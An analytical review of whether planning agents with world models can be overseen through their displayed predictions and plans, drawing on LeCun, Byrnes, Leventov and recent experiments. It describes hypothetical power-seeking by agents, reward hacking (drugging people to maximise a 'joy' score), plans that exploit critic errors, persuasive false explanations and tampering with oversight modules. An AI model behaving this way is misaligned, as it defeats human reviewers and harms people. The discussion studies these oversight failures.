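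The other condition concerns scope. A network may have only what Li and colleagues call a local world model, which represents the world in a readable way in some situations but not others. They suspect this is the most people can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A delivery robot's states might be easy to read in an ordinary corridor and unreadable during a fire, when a reviewer would most want to know what the robot expected.

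### A written objective does not make motives foreseeable

In his 2023 reply to LeCun, Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an objective that would give strong reasons to expect a controllable or kind agent, though he does not dispute that designers could write down an objective. He also argues that people with the code in front of them could still fail to foresee what the agent would pursue. His reply would matter even if people could read every latent state.

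LeCun describes the intrinsic cost with examples rather than pseudocode, including hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. Byrnes thinks each of these three drives would give a capable agent a reason to seek control over its situation. If people might not recharge it, for example, the agent could lower its expected cost by getting access to a charger without asking. The tendency of different goals to favour the same means, such as power and self-preservation, is called instrumental convergence. Byrnes argues that deleting the three drives would not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would also give it a reason to seek control.

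LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a lower cost when people nearby are joyful. Since he doesn't say how to build them, Byrnes sketches a procedure and warns that it is a guess:

1. Engineers record video from the robot's camera while it moves about.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether those people are joyful, whether it is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
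3. Engineers combine the ratings into a weighted score, with pain counting against it, and train a network to predict the score from a frame.
4. They freeze this network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

An auditor could inspect every rating and weight, yet the agent could get close to the highest possible score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips, so that they thanked it deliriously. With equal weights, that scene might score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40, and a pleasant conversation 8 + 7 + 8 + 2 − 1 = 24. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the agent to avoid every outcome of this sort. He does not say that it certainly would do this, since people know that heroin feels good and most do not seek it.

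Two learned networks must generalise for the objective to work as intended. One is the scorer, which learned from frames that people rated and must then score scenes unlike any of them. Byrnes imagines an agent whose score rises when it watches films of happy people. It starts to edit such films, and while trying out settings it finds a texture that raises the score more than any real person does. The agent's own search has found an adversarial example, an input on which a network makes a large error.

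The critic, too, has to generalise from the costs the agent has met so far. An agent that can invent new technology will consider plans that would change the world in ways it has never experienced, and the critic will greatly underestimate the cost of some of them. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so its search favours those mistakes. Byrnes notes that people would call such a plan an exploit of an odd case in the critic, while the agent would rate it a brilliant solution.

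Searching harder makes this worse. Suppose the delivery robot's candidate routes all have a true score of 50, and each estimate is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the planner compares two routes and picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 2 points too low on average. If it compares a thousand, the estimate will be about 13 points too low. The planner then reports a score of about 37 for a route no better than the rest, and a reviewer who trusts the number will think the route is an excellent choice. Researchers have measured planners exploiting errors of this kind in their models.

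One of Byrnes's readers objected that LeCun's cost module scores latent states, not raw video. Byrnes replied that both problems would remain. The scorer might generalise better, but people would find it harder to label its training data. If the agent notices someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label depends on which of these the latent state is about, so labellers would have to interpret the state first. He also sees some promise in penalising plans that take the agent far from familiar situations, but says the obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research.

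Byrnes's argument is strongest for agents with a very wide choice of actions. A robot choosing between two known routes has little to exploit. The argument also leaves open a defence that LeCun's advocates rely on, which is to read each plan and reject the bad ones. A reviewer would almost certainly notice a step that involved buying restraints, but might well approve "adjust the texture of the film". In a footnote, Byrnes suggests that researchers who could interpret the trained critic well enough could connect the designers' intentions directly to the agent's motives, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. He therefore also sees a use for interpretability, but would apply it to the critic rather than the cost formula.

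In April 2025, Steven Byrnes extended his criticism of LeCun to another proposal for powerful reinforcement-learning agents in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He considers that approach closer to MuZero than to language models. *Foom & Doom 2* traces part of the difficulty to reward functions being code rather than natural language. Designers also write the rewards for model-free policies in code, so his argument gives no reason to prefer those policies, but it does undercut the claim that a visible objective makes a planner's goals plain.

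### Leventov's modified design and Byrnes's answer

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov tries to repair LeCun's design, the hierarchical version of the joint-embedding architecture. He first questions whether a conflict between selfish and social drives is a defect, since people live with such conflicts and a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the hands of somebody with bad intentions.

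His main addition is a module called the Altruism Controller, which would keep statistics on how much of a plan's cost comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources, in each kind of situation and at each level of planning. For example, saving energy normally dominates the planning of an arm movement, while the wellbeing of people nearby normally dominates the plan for a whole day. If instrumental terms made up an unusually large share of a day plan's cost, or if the situation were entirely new, the controller would adjust the actor or make the agent plan again at a higher level.

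This amounts to an automatic audit, and it is possible only because the designers built the cost as a sum of named terms. But if the terms are flawed, the audit is too. The heroin plan scores extremely well on the social terms, so the controller would classify it as driven by concern for people and would not flag it. Leventov accepts that the controller could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it. He adds that a robot able to tamper with itself could also change the supposedly immutable cost, and that other current approaches to alignment offer no proof of safety either.

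Leventov proposes addressing the two generalisation problems by having the agent rely more on scientific theories than on intuitive guesses, and by having people and AI systems keep reconciling their theories with one another. The critic could have separate components that check whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, physics, psychology and other disciplines. He calls all this "easier said than done". People do not agree on these disciplines, and he is unsure whether a network could learn them by imitation.

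Byrnes answered in the comments that he still could not picture the source code, even setting aside the problem of disagreement. He wrote that if the only opinions that counted were those of one imagined person, Alice, who is sure what good philosophy, mathematics and physics look like, he would still have "no idea what code to write".

Leventov responded with a long follow-up post in which he abandoned the cost module. Under his proposal, developers would first build an agent on a powerful language model and have it criticise and revise its own plans using approved textbooks. They would then train LeCun's agent on the finished plans, along with written explanations. In a discussion of the post, Leventov concluded that LeCun's design probably won't save us unless we already have an aligned agent built on a language model. His answer to Byrnes's request for a procedure therefore assumed a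 solution to much the same problem in a different kind of system.

In the follow-up, a reviewer would now see a text that the agent generates to explain a plan it has formed in latent states. Leventov recognises that such an agent could learn to write persuasive explanations for bad plans, and proposes training it on rejected drafts as examples of what to avoid. Fluent text would make the plan look readable, but a reviewer would need separate evidence that the text matched the latent plan.

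### Whether the comparison is the right one

Leventov's follow-up uses a language model where LeCun wanted a world model and a cost, which suggests a third position, that the debate compares the wrong things. Capable policies may also contain models of the world and plan. On this view, a reviewer needs reasoning that people can read and that actually produces the action, whichever part of the agent it happens in.

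Li and colleagues' definition supports the first part of this because it can apply to a network with no component for prediction. They cite Erik Wijmans and colleagues, who reported map-like representations in the memories of blind navigation agents trained without an explicit world model. If a linear probe can find a floor plan in a policy, the policy passes a test that a component called a "world model" may fail. Jonathan Richens and colleagues add theoretical support with a proof that, under certain assumptions, agents able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of their environment.

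The modules of an explicit planner may not divide the work as their names suggest. A commenter on Byrnes's post expected both the actor and the critic to develop specialised world models, and thought that values and plans could leak into the module labelled as the world model unless developers actively prevented it. He suggested ignoring the labels and looking at the architecture and the training method. LeCun's agent is also hard to classify, because it plans unfamiliar tasks and hands practised ones to a policy.

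Agents without a separate world model can also produce readable reasoning. A reader of Leventov's follow-up asked why anyone would use an aligned agent based on a language model to train a less interpretable one of LeCun's type. The reader argued that an agent that calls a language model many times is much easier to interpret than the language model alone, because each small step ends in a sentence. Leventov disagreed and expected the two types of agent to be about equally interpretable. A sentence is certainly easier to read than a latent state, but someone would still have to show that the agent acts on its sentences, just as they would have to show that a planner acts on the rollout it displays.

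Byrnes's answer to the commenter who distrusted labels is the best reply to this third position. He concedes that the world model and the critic may each be a trillion uninterpretable numbers, but argues that having two of them still matters. Developers know where each one is in memory, what it does and what training updates it, so they can try more kinds of intervention. They can't do this with a floor plan hidden in a policy until somebody finds it, and a probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. The advantage is real, but it mainly helps engineers who already have the tools to interpret what they find.

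### The four disputed questions

Advocates and critics disagree on four matters that experiments can test.

1. **Can people read what a world model predicts?** Vendrov expected that they could learn to read its hidden states, while his critics expected a mess. Readings of the present scene are not enough to decide this, because a reviewer has to understand the predicted states too.
2. **Does the plan on display produce the action?** Advocates can point to the planner's search, which selects the action by its predicted outcome. But the agent may replan after one step, hand the task to a policy, or show a decoded picture that leaves out what drove the score.
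3. **Are model-free policies as closed as the comparison assumes?** If researchers can find models and plans inside ordinary policies, and can change the policy's behavior by editing them, an explicit world model has a smaller advantage. The comparison should also count the work of finding them.
4. **Does planning add failures that inspection misses?** Byrnes's argument implies that a search will favour plans on which the model, the scorer or the critic is wrong. Such a plan comes with a good score and perhaps a convincing rollout, so a reviewer could read everything on display correctly and still approve it.

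## Whether people can read what a world model predicts

Reviewers can judge a plan only to the extent that they can read the prediction it is based on, and designers choose the form of that prediction.

### From programs to bare latent states

Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that a person will step out of a doorway if the robot takes the corridor. A reviewer would see that prediction in these forms under five common designs, listed from most to least readable.

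| What the model predicts | What the reviewer would see | What the design costs |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in a program or symbolic model | "person in corridor: true", and the rule that produced it | Somebody has to supply the concepts, and the model can represent nothing outside them |
| Text | "Someone will probably step out of the second doorway" | Vague about distance, speed and timing |
| Video | A clip of a person stepping out | A lot of computation for each candidate plan |
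| Latent states, with a decoder | A picture that another network draws from the latent state | The picture may show things the model never predicted |
| Latent states, without a decoder | A list of numbers and a score | Cheap to plan with, but unreadable until somebody builds a tool |

A symbolic planning model lists the conditions that must hold before each action and the facts that change afterwards, so a person can see why it makes each prediction. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) treat explanation as a way of reconciling the agent's model with the model a person has of the agent. For example, if a robot takes a detour because its model lists a lift as broken, telling a caretaker who expected it to use the lift about the fault is enough to explain the detour. This only works if the person and the machine share a vocabulary. Sreedharan and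 colleagues warn that systems that learn from data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms.

A model that predicts in text, such as a language model describing the result of an action, uses words people already know. It can also state things that a picture can't show, for example that the parcel will arrive after the office has closed. But text can be vague, since "the arm will pass close to the cup" could mean one centimetre or ten, and a clearly worded prediction can still be false.

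Some designs use language only for the goal. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents LAGO, a planner that converts an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon" into five intermediate latent states and searches for actions that pass near them. An operator can read the instruction but not the five subgoals. The researchers avoided generating pictures of the subgoals because that takes a lot of computation. Without the pictures, LAGO succeeded in 84% of trials in a grid world with deadly water tiles, at a difficulty where a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations succeeded in 30%.

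### LeCun's objection to pictures

LeCun recommends that world models predict abstract representations, because a network that has to reproduce every leaf and reflection wastes capacity on details that don't matter for the task. But these predictions are harder for a human reviewer to check than video, which people can watch without extra tools. Liu (2026) writes in *Probing the Latent World* that joint-embedding models, which predict such representations, remove the visual check that generative models allow, and calls this a necessary consequence of the architecture.

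In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory agrees that pixel-perfect reconstruction should not be the ultimate goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost. The team also cautions that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator, and that a compact state that is excellent for control can produce poor images.

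Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, provide some evidence of the drawbacks of reconstruction. They trained four models of roughly equal size on six simulated manipulation tasks. Every scene included moving distractors that never affected the task, such as grey boxes larger than the objects the arm had to handle. They then fitted linear probes to each model's latent states and used R² to measure how well the probes could recover the task state (the positions of the arm and the object, for example) and the positions of the distractors. R² is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

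| Model | Trained to reconstruct images | R² for task state | R² for distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | No | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Reconstruction-based world action model | Yes | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Dreamer | Yes | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| LeWM | No | 0.62 | 0.00 |

The best-performing reconstruction-based model retained nearly as much information about the task as LeWAM, and most of the information about the distractors. Its policy did slightly worse than a reference policy, which Hegde and colleagues attribute to the capacity the model used to reconstruct pixels. This suggests that keeping the whole scene reduces performance only modestly.

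The researchers count it as a success that LeWAM ignores the distractors, and this is useful for controlling an arm. But a reviewer may need the latent state to include them. It omits the boxes because they made no difference in the training data, and it could also omit a person who always stood behind the shelf while the robot was learning. No decoder can recover information that the encoder left out of the latent state.

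### What a decoder adds of its own

Researchers who build latent models often add a decoder after training. In a typical example, *H-JEPA* (2026), which describes a hierarchical world model, the researchers froze the trained model, encoded a set of frames, and trained a small network to reconstruct each frame from its latent state. Freezing the model keeps the decoder from changing the model's predictions, but the decoder can still add details that are missing from the latent state, because it learns from its training images what scenes usually look like.

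The effect is easiest to see in a decoder trained to minimise squared error. Its best possible output for a latent state z is the average of all the images x that could have produced that state:

D(z) = E[x | z]

Suppose the robot's latent state contains no information about whether anyone is in the corridor, and 3 in 10 training images of that corridor showed a person in the same spot. The best decoder would average these images and draw a faint figure at 30% strength. A generative decoder, which draws one plausible image, would draw a solid person in about 3 of every 10 pictures and an empty corridor in the rest. A reviewer would naturally read any of these pictures as a forecast about a person, though the model had made none. When a learned component produces the readable output, one can't tell how much of it came from the model under study, which Liu calls the attribution problem.

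The world model in *RoboJEPA* can predict five latent states per second, and a generative decoder expands them into video at 20 frames per second. The decoder therefore makes up, by design, the three frames between each pair of predictions. This is harmless in a demonstration video, but a reviewer checking whether the gripper clips a cup between two predicted states would be looking at made-up frames.

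### Testing decoders against real scenes

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could trust their decoders. LePlanner is a controller that drafts a plan, rolls it forward in a frozen copy of LeWM, and uses the predicted results to correct the draft three times. Its objective is a distance between latent states, each made up of 192 numbers. The researchers trained the decoders afterwards to show what the controller was predicting. No action depends on the decoders, because they are outside the control loop.

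The decoders varied in accuracy. In TwoRooms, where an agent must go through a doorway to reach a target, the decoder's error was 324 times lower than the error from always drawing the average image. In PushT, where a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position, it was only 3.7 times lower on fresh frames. Bansal and colleagues consider the PushT decoder good enough to show where the block is, but warn against treating its blur as evidence about the world model.

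To separate the decoder's mistakes from the model's, they compared three pictures of each moment:

1. the real frame
2. the real frame after encoding and decoding
3. the decoded prediction

Differences between the real frame and its re-encoded version cannot come from the prediction, since the model hasn't predicted anything yet. Bansal and colleagues attribute them entirely to the decoder, though the encoder may also have lost some of the detail. Any further difference in the decoded prediction comes from the world model.

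In one TwoRooms rollout, the predictions were accurate only for the first block of actions. After that, the predicted agent got stuck against the dividing wall, while the real agent went through the doorway and finished within the permitted distance of the target. The decoder is nearly exact in TwoRooms, so the error came from the prediction and not from the decoding. A reviewer who had watched the predicted rollout in advance would have had good reason to reject a plan that worked. In the PushT example, errors grew gradually and the predicted block stayed close to the real one.

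Hegde and colleagues added a decoder to LeWAM in the same way and decoded three real frames followed by five predicted ones. In PushT, the decoded pictures showed the block in the right place, but its angle was blurry. The angle was just as blurry in the decoded real frames, so prediction did not cause the blur. The distractors had almost vanished from the predicted frames. In a task where the arm lifts an object, the distractor boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. The researchers think the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes, and their probes support this because they found no usable information about the boxes in the latent states. Without the probes, a viewer would have had no reason to doubt the boxes in the pictures.

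In *Qantara* (2026), the researchers trained the decoder alongside the world model, on predicted states instead of encoded frames, without letting the decoder's training affect the model. The decoder learned from the kind of state it would later have to turn into pictures. The pictures remained coherent over six predicted steps, but finer details drifted after a few steps, including the angle of the block in PushT and the agent's position in the two-room task. The researchers class all of these as details, but the agent's position is the only thing a reviewer needs to know in the two-room task.

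Predicted states drift away from encoded ones as a rollout gets longer, so a decoder should draw encoded states sharply and also handle drifted ones. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) tested a separate decoder for each kind of state. This did worse than a single shared decoder in 7 of 10 configurations, though it helped a lot when a very simple decoder had to read a large latent state. A decoder that handles drift well has a drawback for auditing, because if it has learned to draw the correct scene from a slightly wrong state, its picture can look more accurate than the state the planner is using.

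Drift can also be hard to spot because it may affect only a small part of the scene. *MEND* (2026) found that prediction errors in latent world models, which it calls latent hallucinations, are concentrated in a few of the tokens that encode an image. A decoded frame can therefore be mostly right but wrong about the one object that matters.

### Probes and interventions

A probe predicts something specific from the latent state, such as where the cup is, so it has less room than a decoder to introduce false detail. Probes still need controls, because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Hegde and colleagues refitted each of their probes to shuffled answers, which no longer matched the latent states. The scores fell to zero or below, as expected if the original readings came from the latent states.

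Probing V-JEPA 2 without choosing the questions in advance has so far recovered little information. In one small study, Liu sorted the encoder's latent vectors into eight symbols without giving the sorting procedure any information about their content. The symbols differed significantly between video clips of different kinds of action, but they carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the difference, out of a possible 3. Liu presents this as an early stage of a longer programme and does not claim to know what any symbol means, so a reviewer cannot read them yet.

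A probe that accurately reads a world model's state on observed frames may not read its predicted states as well. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) compared two world models on how well a probe could recover a hidden velocity. The models tied on the observed part of the sequence, and one did better only when both had to predict without new observations or when the actions were varied.

The same work shows a problem for reviewers who want to ask what would happen under a different plan. When the researchers trained the model only on the actions that had occurred, the part of the network that represents the effect of actions did almost nothing. It started to work once they also trained the model on alternative actions. Someone who asked the first version of the model what would happen if the robot took the corridor at half speed might get a readable answer that hardly depended on the speed.

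Researchers could also apply the causal test that Li and colleagues require by intervening on a prediction. They could find the direction in latent space that a probe decodes as the cup's position, move the state along it, and roll the model forward again. If the decoded cup moves but the later predictions and the planner's scores stay the same, the planner does not use the feature that the probe found.

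### Accurate readings of inaccurate forecasts

Even a perfect decoder would only tell people what the model predicts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, ask whether the predictions match what happens. They use the word "faithful" for a model whose latent states follow the environment, which is a separate matter from whether a displayed plan produces the agent's action. Their main condition is

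f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

where f is the environment's true transition, f̂ is the model's, and r converts a real state into a latent one by rendering and encoding it. Encoding a scene and then predicting the effect of an action should give the same latent state as carrying out the action and then encoding the result. They also require that r never give two different real states the same latent state.

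Latent rollout consistency compares the latent states a model predicts when rolled forward through a recorded sequence of actions with those the encoder produces from the real observations. The score is an R² expressed as a percentage.

An experiment with CartPole showed why probes cannot replace rollout consistency as a measure. It added noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator of the task, in which an agent swings a pole upright by moving a cart. Probes still recovered the cart and pole perfectly from each state, but the agent's reward and the rollout consistency both fell, so an auditor using only probes would have missed the problem.

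They then tested three trained models on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, whose training depends on the task's reward, could solve a task even when their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for the inaccurate model. LeWM learns only to predict, and a planner has to use its predictions to act. In CartPole, the three models had these scores ten steps ahead:

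| Model | Consistency when trained on exact states | Consistency when trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% |

LeWM made accurate short forecasts from images but controlled the pole poorly. It earned a reward of 151, compared with 757 when it received exact states, because swinging the pole up takes much longer than the forecasts stayed useful. So neither a good task score nor a good ten-step forecast was enough to show that people could rely on a longer rollout.

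Part of the trouble was that probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions. Errors for positions were, in most conditions, 0 to 7% of those of a control fitted to shuffled data, while errors for velocities were 3 to 22%. Giving image-trained models the true velocities at the start of a rollout substantially improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not those of DreamerV3. Velocity is also hard to check in a decoded frame, since a still picture of a trolley near a doorway looks the same whether the trolley is parked or rolling.

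The paper's abstract claims that none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This is slightly overstated, because LeWM, when given exact states, predicted CartPole almost perfectly for 30 steps and performed well. The tasks were also small and deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that every latent world model fails this way.

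### What people do with displayed outcomes

Few experiments have tested whether seeing an agent's expected outcomes helps people. In the best-known early experiments, participants watched agents play strategy games. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Prashan Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people and gave some of them explanations that traced how an action would affect the agent's goals. These participants predicted the agent's behavior better than those who received other kinds of explanation.

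In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues divided 124 participants into four groups. One group saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from an action, another saw heat maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither, so showing expected rewards alone had no clear benefit. Such a display doesn't require a world model, because the bars came from the agent's value estimates.

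Later experiments have looked at explanations of an agent's mistakes and at false explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised online trial with 70 people, of whom 37 received explanations and 33 did not. Participants tried to identify which features of the agent's surroundings had caused it to do something unexpected. The researchers hypothesised that explanations would improve accuracy, satisfaction and trust, and make the task less mentally demanding. Of these measures, only accuracy depends on the explanation being right. A convincing false one could raise satisfaction and trust just as much.

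*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is better designed for studying over-trust. Its 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without and then with written explanations. They also judged whether each explanation contained hallucinations. The researchers separately checked which ones did, so the hallucinations participants noticed could be compared with those actually present.

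These experiments measured whether people could explain or predict what an agent did. None of them required participants to stop a bad plan before the agent carried it out, which is what a reviewer of a planning agent would have to do.

### Too many rollouts to read

That job also involves far more material than participants saw in any of these studies. Bansal and colleagues compared LePlanner with a standard search that tries 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 five-step rollouts for a single decision. At five seconds per rollout, a person would need 12 and a half hours to watch them all. Hegde and colleagues used a smaller search, with 64 candidates in each of three rounds, and watching those 192 rollouts would take 16 minutes. Both planners carry out only the first part of the chosen plan before they search again.

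LePlanner produces just four drafts of one plan per decision, which a person could watch in 20 seconds. In one TwoRooms example, the decoded end point moved visibly closer to the goal with each correction. But the reviewer sees only how one plan developed, whereas a search contains alternatives, so the reviewer could ask why the planner rejected a safer one.

Software could select which rollouts to show, such as the winner, the runner-up and the one with the worst predicted harm, but the reviewer would then depend on that selection being right. If the software identifies harm with a probe that cannot detect people behind shelves, it will leave out rollouts the reviewer needs to see.

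A short, clear display may also persuade people more than it should. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their methods for fitting explanations to a person's expectations can also be used to deceive. A display can mislead unintentionally too, as when LeWAM's decoder drew boxes in the wrong place because of how it was trained. An experiment could measure this danger by giving reviewers a mixture of good and bad plans, including some with plausible but false rollouts. If reviewers who saw the rollouts approved more bad plans than those who saw only the proposed actions, the display would be making supervision worse.

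## Whether the plan on display is what the agent acts on

A reviewer can read a plan correctly and still misjudge the agent, because something other than the plan may produce the action. The agent may act from a policy that never consults the plan, or drop the plan one step after displaying it. Even when an agent searches before every move, the learned policy that guides the search may mostly determine its choice.

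The direct check is to change the plan and see whether the action changes, as in Li and colleagues' causal test. If the delivery robot takes the detour because its model puts the corridor's collision risk at 0.02, an engineer who overwrites that number with 0.001 should see it take the corridor, which would now score 31 against the detour's 46. An easier check is to see only whether the plan and the action agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), on robots that write out their reasoning before they move, argues that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. The robot with the old rule about office hours would pass an agreement check every morning, since its table of scores also favours the detour.

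### Forecasts that the policy never consults

DreamerV3's actor picks each action without looking ahead. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) note in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the Dreamer agents use imagined data only to compute the policy. Zidan and colleagues call a policy trained this way "reactive".

The rollout may still be a good forecast, because the actor in it will also drive the robot. If the model predicts the next states accurately, the actor will make the same choices in the real building, so a reviewer who saw the robot hit a trolley in the rollout would have good reason to stop it.

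The rollout can't show a comparison of the corridor and the detour behind the choice, because the actor did not compare them when it chose. If engineers corrected the world model's estimate of the corridor's collision risk, the robot would keep using the corridor until they retrained the actor.

### Plans that last one step

MuZero searches before each move, and an interface could show a reviewer the line of play that the search visited most. But like V-JEPA 2-AC, MuZero carries out only the first step before it plans again, and the new search may favour a different continuation. The displayed line is therefore strong evidence about the next move but weaker evidence about later moves.

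Frequent replanning can also make every plan wrong in the same direction. Bansal and colleagues describe this problem in controllers whose objective is to be at the goal when the plan ends. Suppose a plan has five blocks of actions and reaches the goal in the fifth. The controller carries out the first block, then makes a new five-block plan that also reaches the goal in the fifth. The agent can keep approaching the goal while repeatedly delaying its arrival, which Bansal and colleagues call "horizon-reset procrastination". A reviewer could read each plan correctly, and each plan would produce the next action, yet the agent might never reach the goal.

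In the PushT task, a standard search planner succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block of actions and in 90% when it carried out five blocks before replanning. Procrastination, where each new plan puts off reaching the goal, would explain a gap like this, though other causes could contribute. Bansal and colleagues trained a controller to reach the goal as early as feasible and then stay there. It succeeded in over 90% of trials while replanning after every block.

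Another remedy is to replan only when predictions fail. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a robot with a small network that compares the predicted images with what the cameras show, and the robot keeps to its plan as long as they match. The researchers wanted efficiency and robustness, but the scheme would also suit a reviewer, since an approved plan would stay in force until the images stopped matching.

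### How much the search decides

MuZero's search does not treat all moves equally. For each simulation, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found for the move, π(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations, and c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with higher π(a) and shrinks as a move is visited more often. When the search ends, MuZero chooses a move by visit counts, not by Q.

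Suppose the delivery robot worked this way. On a scale from 0 to 1, its model values the corridor at 0.6 and the detour at 0.5, but its policy network gives the detour a probability of 0.9. If those values stayed fixed, a search of 50 simulations would use about 41 on the detour, and the robot would most likely take it despite its lower value. A search of 800 simulations would use about 495 on the corridor, and the robot would probably take that instead. A reviewer who saw only the predicted values would expect the robot to take the corridor in both cases, and would probably be wrong about the shorter search. An accurate display would also have to include the policy's probabilities, which the network produces without any explanation.

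Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much MuZero's performance depends on search. MuZero uses search in three places: to compute the targets its policy learns from, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions during evaluation. The researchers trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, using search in only some of these places, and scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero.

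A version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Deeper search for the learning targets alone raised this to 68.5, and search for choosing training actions alone raised it to 66.7. With both, the median was 90.3. Searching at play time therefore accounted for the last 9.7 points, but the tasks differed greatly:

| Task | Score without search at play time (full MuZero = 100) |
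|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 32.6 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (making a simulated figure stand) | 87.7 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (making a simulated animal run) | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 |
| Hero (an Atari game) | 100.3 |

In Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against a strong amateur program when it searched and 40% when it played directly from its policy, without search. In Sokoban, it solved 97% of levels with search and 85% without. In Hero, searching at play time made no difference to the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found much the same on Atari when they cut the search to a single simulation.

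These scores are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. MuZero's policy learns to copy the results of its searches, so the two will often choose the same move. Removing the search then does not change the move, even though the search selected it. To find out how often the plan made a difference, researchers would have to count the moves that the search changed, but Hamrick and colleagues compared rewards.

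They also found that the search needed the policy. When they switched to a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. They attributed this to the value estimates, which were less reliable for moves the policy rarely makes.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, looked for the same weakness in the model. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For every possible short sequence of actions, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence actually earned. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Searching with the learned model but without guidance from the policy worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed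 completely in the other two tasks.

Jinke He and colleagues removed MuZero's value network to isolate the model's contribution. Planning guided by the policy then beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In ordinary play, with the value network in place, planning did substantially better than the policy alone in all three tasks. They suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better internal representation of values and moves.

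This is a problem for a reviewer who wants to use the model to score an alternative plan, because the model was least accurate about the actions the agent was least likely to take.

### Predicting an agent's next five moves

If plans are faithful, they should help an outsider predict what an agent will do. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger compared the predictability of agents with and without explicit plans, in what they call the first formal comparison of its kind. They used Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Most levels have several solutions, and the researchers tested on unseen levels.

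The study covered four kinds of agent, each trained on 25 million steps of play. MuZero has a world model and plans with a fixed search procedure. Thinker also has a world model but learns how to use it, through extra actions that run simulations. DRC is a model-free recurrent agent that behaves in some ways as if it planned. IMPALA is a conventional model-free actor-critic agent.

The researchers then froze the agents and trained a separate neural network, the predictor, to forecast their behavior. The predictor had two tasks. The first was to name all of the agent's next five actions, with no credit if any one was wrong. For the second, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and the predictor had to say whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue square had no effect on the game. In the baseline condition the predictor saw only the current state and the current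 action. In the main condition it also saw something from inside the agent:

| Agent | What the predictor saw from inside the agent |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout that the search visited most |
| Thinker | All of its rollouts, with a summary of the search tree |
| DRC | The hidden states of its recurrent network |
| IMPALA | The activations of its last convolutional layer |

With 50,000 training examples, giving the predictor MuZero's plan raised its accuracy on the agent's next five actions from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy on single actions would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the action predictions only moderately.

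For the blue square, plans again improved the forecasts a great deal, and the model-free agents' activations did not help at all. Chung and colleagues think DRC and IMPALA had probably dropped the square from their internal states because it never affected their reward. In support of this, forecasts improved slightly when the predictor was given several of IMPALA's layers instead of only the last, probably because the earlier layers still encoded the square. Chung and colleagues see an advantage for planners, because developers can train a world model to represent things that the reward ignores. This matters most when a badly designed reward leaves out something people care about.

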